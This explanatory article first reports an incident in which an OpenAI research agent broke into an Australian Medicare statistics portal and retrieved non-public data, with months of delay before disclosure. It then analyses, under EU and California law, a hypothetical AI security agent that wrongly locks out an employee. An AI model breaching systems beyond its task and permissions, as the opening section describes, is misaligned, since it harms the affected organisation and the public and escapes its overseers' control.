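Sometimes only the intruder knows about a breach. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data.

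| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach internally, after reviewing billions of agent runs | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | At least 29 more days |
| The agency's security team reads the email | About 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the flaw | Four more days |

The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials heard on about 19 September, nine days after the email, and the public heard a few days later. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that officials were angry about the delay.

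The agency can be faulted for checking the inbox only once a day, and perhaps for taking so long to tell ministers. But 83 of the days passed before OpenAI sent anything. The first 54 are partly excusable, because OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done. The next 29 are much harder to defend, because its security team had already documented the breach. A month earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face within about two days of finding evidence that its agents were responsible.

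The laws in the table would not have helped much. Their deadlines run from when the breached organisation learns of the incident or judges it serious, and Services Australia knew nothing until September. None of them clearly sets a deadline for a company that discovers its own software has broken into someone else's system.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The prime minister was slightly more cautious, saying no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Even if the agent took nothing personal, the delay left open a flaw that anyone could have used without an account or password. Services Australia therefore had to consider other intruders too, which required its own server logs going back at least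 to June. Many organisations keep detailed logs for only a few months, so one that is warned late may be unable to work out whom to tell.

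## An automated lockout under European law

When software disables an employee's account, the employee notices immediately but may not find out why or whom to ask, whereas a customer may never learn that an intruder copied their data.

In a hypothetical case, a dispatcher at a German parcel company swaps shifts with a colleague and starts a night shift at 22:00. She signs in on a replacement laptop and opens the next day's delivery addresses. An AI agent from an outside vendor flags her password as stolen and disables her account without human approval, which Microsoft Defender can also do. No analyst is on duty until 07:00. She cannot work without the account, so her supervisor sends her home, and the company deducts €160 from her pay, eight hours at €20.

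### Whether the company may use her data

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. The parcel company would probably use Article 6(1)(f), which covers processing "necessary for the purposes of the legitimate interests pursued by the controller". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, here the parcel company. The company can't rely on this ground if the employee's interests outweigh its own.

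Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide judges but do not create duties. This one mentions public authorities, computer emergency response teams, network operators and security providers, but not ordinary employers, though the same reasoning applies to them.

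A parcel company also has security duties under the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), unless it is a small business. Recital 51 of the directive encourages member states to promote AI that could improve the detection and prevention of cyberattacks, including "automated or semi-automated tools". The same recital requires such tools to comply with data protection law, including the principles of accuracy, data minimisation, fairness and transparency, so this encouragement does not exempt the company from the GDPR.

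Sign-in times, device names and network addresses easily pass the necessity test, because the agent could not recognise a stolen password without them. Reading the dispatcher's private messages would be much harder to justify. The company could not freely reuse the sign-in times to check her punctuality, since Article 5 limits the use of data to the purposes it was collected for.

### Whether the agent may decide alone

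Whether software may disable the account is a separate legal question from whether the data may be collected. Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

The Court of Justice of the EU, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), interpreted Article 22 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that lenders made the actual decisions. The judges held that calculating a score is itself a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost everyone with a low score. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

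They set out three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly, and Recital 71 mentions that a decision "may include a measure", which should cover disabling an account.
2. The decision must be solely automated. Nobody at the parcel company looked at the case before 07:00.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The third condition is in doubt. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on a challenge by Uber drivers to automatic blocks on their accounts. It found that a temporary block had no lasting effect and so fell outside Article 22. On the same day, it found that the article did cover automated deductions from the pay of drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. The dispatcher was temporarily blocked and also lost pay.

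The SCHUFA judgment weakens the company's possible defence that the agent only disabled an account, and that people sent the dispatcher home and cut her wages. In that case, a low credit score nearly always led to a loan refusal. Likewise, a dispatcher without an account cannot do her job. Article 22 therefore probably applies to a lockout that makes someone lose a shift, but probably not to one that an analyst lifts after ten minutes.

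Having a person approve each lockout would not necessarily take it outside Article 22. European data protection authorities expect that person to consider the evidence and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role in some of Uber's account deactivations was little more than symbolic. Approval by an analyst who confirms two hundred prompts in a shift is open to the same criticism.

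### The exceptions

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations. One is explicit consent, but employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so their consent is seldom valid.

Article 22 also allows such a decision when EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives the security and reliability of a service as one purpose for such a law. But NIS2 requires companies only in general terms to manage security risks, and its recital on AI only encourages the technology. Neither clearly authorises software to lock out employees, and neither includes the safeguards for them that Article 22 requires.

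The third exception applies when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, here the employment contract. The company could argue that it cannot safely employ people on its systems unless software can disable a stolen account within seconds. This is its best argument, but the company has to show that a milder step would not have worked, and the agent could have asked the dispatcher for a second proof of identity. If the exception does apply, Article 22(3) still gives her the right to obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision, but nobody was available to hear her at 22:00.

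The necessity argument may become easier to make. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a person could have made them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to loosening what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its position. The existing Article 22 still applies.

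### What explanation she can demand

If Article 22 covers the lockout, the dispatcher can use Article 15(1)(h) to request "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU clarified what a company has to provide. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

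The judges recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. A company has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

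The parcel company could tell the dispatcher that the agent reacted to a sign-in outside her scheduled hours, a laptop she had not used before, and a large number of addresses opened within minutes. It could add that the agent would have left the account active if she had used her usual laptop. Security analysts did fairly well with this kind of explanation in Rajhans's small experiment.

The "actually applied" standard is hard to meet with an AI agent built on an LLM, because the agent's written justification may be unreliable. Before sending the explanation, the company could check it by rerunning the agent on the saved evidence, with the usual laptop in place of the new one.

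If Article 22 does not apply, the dispatcher can still request a copy of her own data, including the sign-in records and any risk score. But the GDPR normally allows a month for a reply, which is too long to save her shift.

### Trade secrets and security

The vendor might object that an explanation would reveal how its product works. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judges ruled that a company that objects this way must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. They also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The vendor's objection would therefore delay or narrow the explanation, but the vendor could not decide for itself how much to disclose.

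The judgment did not directly address secrecy for security reasons. Article 23 allows EU or national legislation to restrict the right to an explanation for purposes such as detecting crime, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A company cannot create such a restriction in its own security policy. Under Recital 63, even where other people's rights justify withholding some information, the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information".

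### Limits on monitoring staff

The agent could recognise the sign-in as unusual only because it had recorded the dispatcher's earlier sign-ins. The leading European judgment on such monitoring is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), from the European Court of Human Rights. A Romanian company had recorded an engineer's chat messages for about a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. The judges ruled by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had not adequately protected his private life. They wrote that an employer cannot "reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

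The judges listed questions that national courts should consider:

- Did the employer tell staff in advance that it might monitor them, and how?
- How far did the monitoring go, and did it include the content of messages?
- What reasons did the employer have?
- Would a less intrusive method have worked?
- What were the consequences for the employee?
- What safeguards did the employee have?

The parcel company would do well on most of these. It had a good reason for the monitoring, and it recorded sign-ins but not conversations. It would do worse on consequences and safeguards, since the monitoring cost the dispatcher a night's pay and she had no one to contact. A staff policy that mentions only "security monitoring" would probably not have warned her that software could lock her out.

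In Germany, the Works Constitution Act also gives the works council, which employees elect to represent them, a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it would cover the agent's sign-in records. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The council could insist that the company never use the records for appraisals, that someone be on call at night and that anyone wrongly locked out receive full pay. It cannot bargain away employees' rights under the GDPR, because the Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that such workplace agreements must comply with the regulation.

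A works council may be the dispatcher's best protection, since it can negotiate before the company installs the agent. Her individual rights mostly help after she has lost the shift. But many smaller companies have no works council, and representatives in other EU countries may only have a right to be informed and consulted.

### Security tools in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that qualify, and two are relevant here. One is safety components of critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. The other is systems intended to make decisions about working relationships or to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers.

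| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious software at a power company | Probably not | Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components |
| Checking sign-ins for stolen passwords | Unclear, but probably not | The purpose is to find intruders, though the method is to monitor employees |
| Ranking employees by how suspicious their behaviour is | Probably | The software evaluates the workers themselves |
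| Using sign-in records to appraise staff | Yes | The software monitors and evaluates performance |

The dispatcher's case is in the second row. An agent that can stop someone working affects the working relationship, whatever its designers intended, though the company would say that this one only checks her identity and does not judge her as an employee. In 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Annex III exempts minor uses, but not systems that profile people, as behaviour analytics does.

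These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the act, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems in Annex III, and the trade association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The regulation's recitals attribute compliance problems partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

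From December 2027, an employer using a high-risk system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a person made the final decision, so an employer could not avoid it by having an analyst approve every lockout. These protections do not cover the dispatcher if the agent in her case is not high-risk.

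The amendments also require employers to support their staff's understanding of AI, where previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. Employers may now process sensitive data, such as health data, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in AI systems that are not high-risk. An employer could use this permission to check whether its agent wrongly locks out screen reader users more often than other staff, which the rules on health data previously gave it a good excuse not to do.

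### Who answers for the error

The dispatcher's claim is mainly against her employer.

| Who | Main rule | What it means for the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | GDPR Article 82; employment law | She can claim her lost pay, and possibly compensation for distress |
| Managers | NIS2 Article 20 | They answer for the company's security measures, not to her |
| Vendor | GDPR Article 82; its contract with the employer | She can claim only if it broke its own duties |
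| Analyst | Employment law | She has no claim under the GDPR |

Her simplest claim is for wages and does not involve data protection. Under section 615 of the German Civil Code, an employer generally has to pay employees who were ready to work, even if it could not or did not let them. She would only have to show that she came in for her shift.

A claim under Article 82 requires a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. A mistaken lockout is not automatically a breach, so she would have to show, for example, that Article 22 prohibited it. The Court of Justice has ruled that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, so €160 is enough. The employer escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible, and it cannot do so merely by blaming an employee who acted under its authority. The data protection authority can also fine a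 company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 22.

Under Article 20 of NIS2, managers must approve their company's security measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must ensure that managers can be liable if the company fails in its duty to manage security risks. In Germany, managers who neglect their duties owe compensation to the company, not to its employees. The rules also give managers more reason to fear a missed attack than a wrongful lockout, because it is easier to show that weak security broke NIS2. A manager setting the agent's threshold may therefore give little weight to people like the dispatcher.

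The vendor is normally a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's instructions. Under Article 82 it is liable only if it broke the duties the GDPR places on processors or ignored the employer's lawful instructions. If the agent makes a mistake while working as agreed, the vendor has done neither. The employer could try to recover the €160 under its contract with the vendor, although software contracts often limit such claims.

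New EU rules on defective products cover software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not for a shift lost to a lockout. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

If an analyst had approved the lockout, the dispatcher's GDPR claim would still be against the company. German labour courts also limit what an employer can recover from an employee for a mistake at work, and they allow no recovery for slight negligence. The analyst could still face discipline or blame, which would be unfair if the employer had set a pace that left no time to check the agent's verdicts.

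### Secrecy against the right to object

Security teams have good reasons to keep detection methods secret. An intruder who knows that the agent reacts to 200 opened records in ten minutes can open 150. If the account is stolen, a notice sent to its mailbox goes to the thief. An employee who is copying customer data for a competitor could use an early warning to destroy the evidence.

However, the person locked out often has the fact that would settle the case. The dispatcher knew about the shift swap, which was missing from the agent's data. If employees cannot object, the company will also miss some of its errors, overestimate the agent's precision, and have no reason to raise the threshold.

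Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. An intruder who is locked out after opening 200 records learns something about the limit even without an explanation. Telling the dispatcher which three facts mattered would reveal little more, as long as the company leaves out the exact thresholds. Secrecy is much easier to justify while the company is investigating a suspected insider, because even confirming the investigation could ruin it.

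The parcel company could protect both interests as follows:

1. **Notice, within minutes.** The company texts the dispatcher's private phone, using the number in her staff record. The message tells her that software has disabled her account as a precaution and gives a number to call. It does not accuse her of anything.
2. **Human review, within half an hour.** Someone on call checks her identity, listens to her explanation and can restore the account. If the reviewer is still unsure, her supervisor finds her other work, and she is paid for the shift in any case.
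3. **Explanation, within a few days.** The company tells her in plain language which data counted against her and what would have changed the result. It keeps the thresholds back, but has them ready for the data protection authority.
4. **Audit log.** The company saves the evidence the agent had, the model version, the action, the reviewer's decision and the time until the account worked again. Few people can read the log, and the company deletes entries after a fixed period.

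If the company suspects an insider, it could consult its data protection officer, who independently monitors its compliance with the GDPR, about delaying the notice. The company would record the reason for the delay and set an end date, so that the delay could not become permanent unnoticed.

Suppose the company has 400 automatic lockouts a year and 1% are wrong, the most that Microsoft's precision standard would allow. Paying for the four lost shifts would cost €640. Reviewing all 400 lockouts for half an hour each would take 200 hours and cost much more, but an analyst has to investigate the 396 real attacks anyway. The added expense is mostly having someone available at night, which a small company could pay its security provider to cover.

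A quick review also improves the company's legal position. The software still made the decision, but a dispatcher who is back at work by 22:30 would struggle to show that it significantly affected her. If she succeeded, and the company relied on the contract exception, the review would give her the human intervention that Article 22(3) requires.

### California

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which employers must follow from 1 January 2027, cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as hiring, pay, work assignments and suspension. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they can interpret the software's output, consider other relevant information and change the decision. Covered businesses must notify people before using such software, explain on request how it reached a decision, and let them opt out, though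 in some cases a business can instead offer an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. A lockout that makes an employee miss a shift might count as a decision about pay or work, but the rules do not mention account lockouts specifically. Businesses may leave out of their explanations trade secrets and information that would compromise their ability to detect security incidents. A Californian employer can therefore initially decide what to withhold, whereas under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a European employer must submit a disputed trade secret to an authority or a court.
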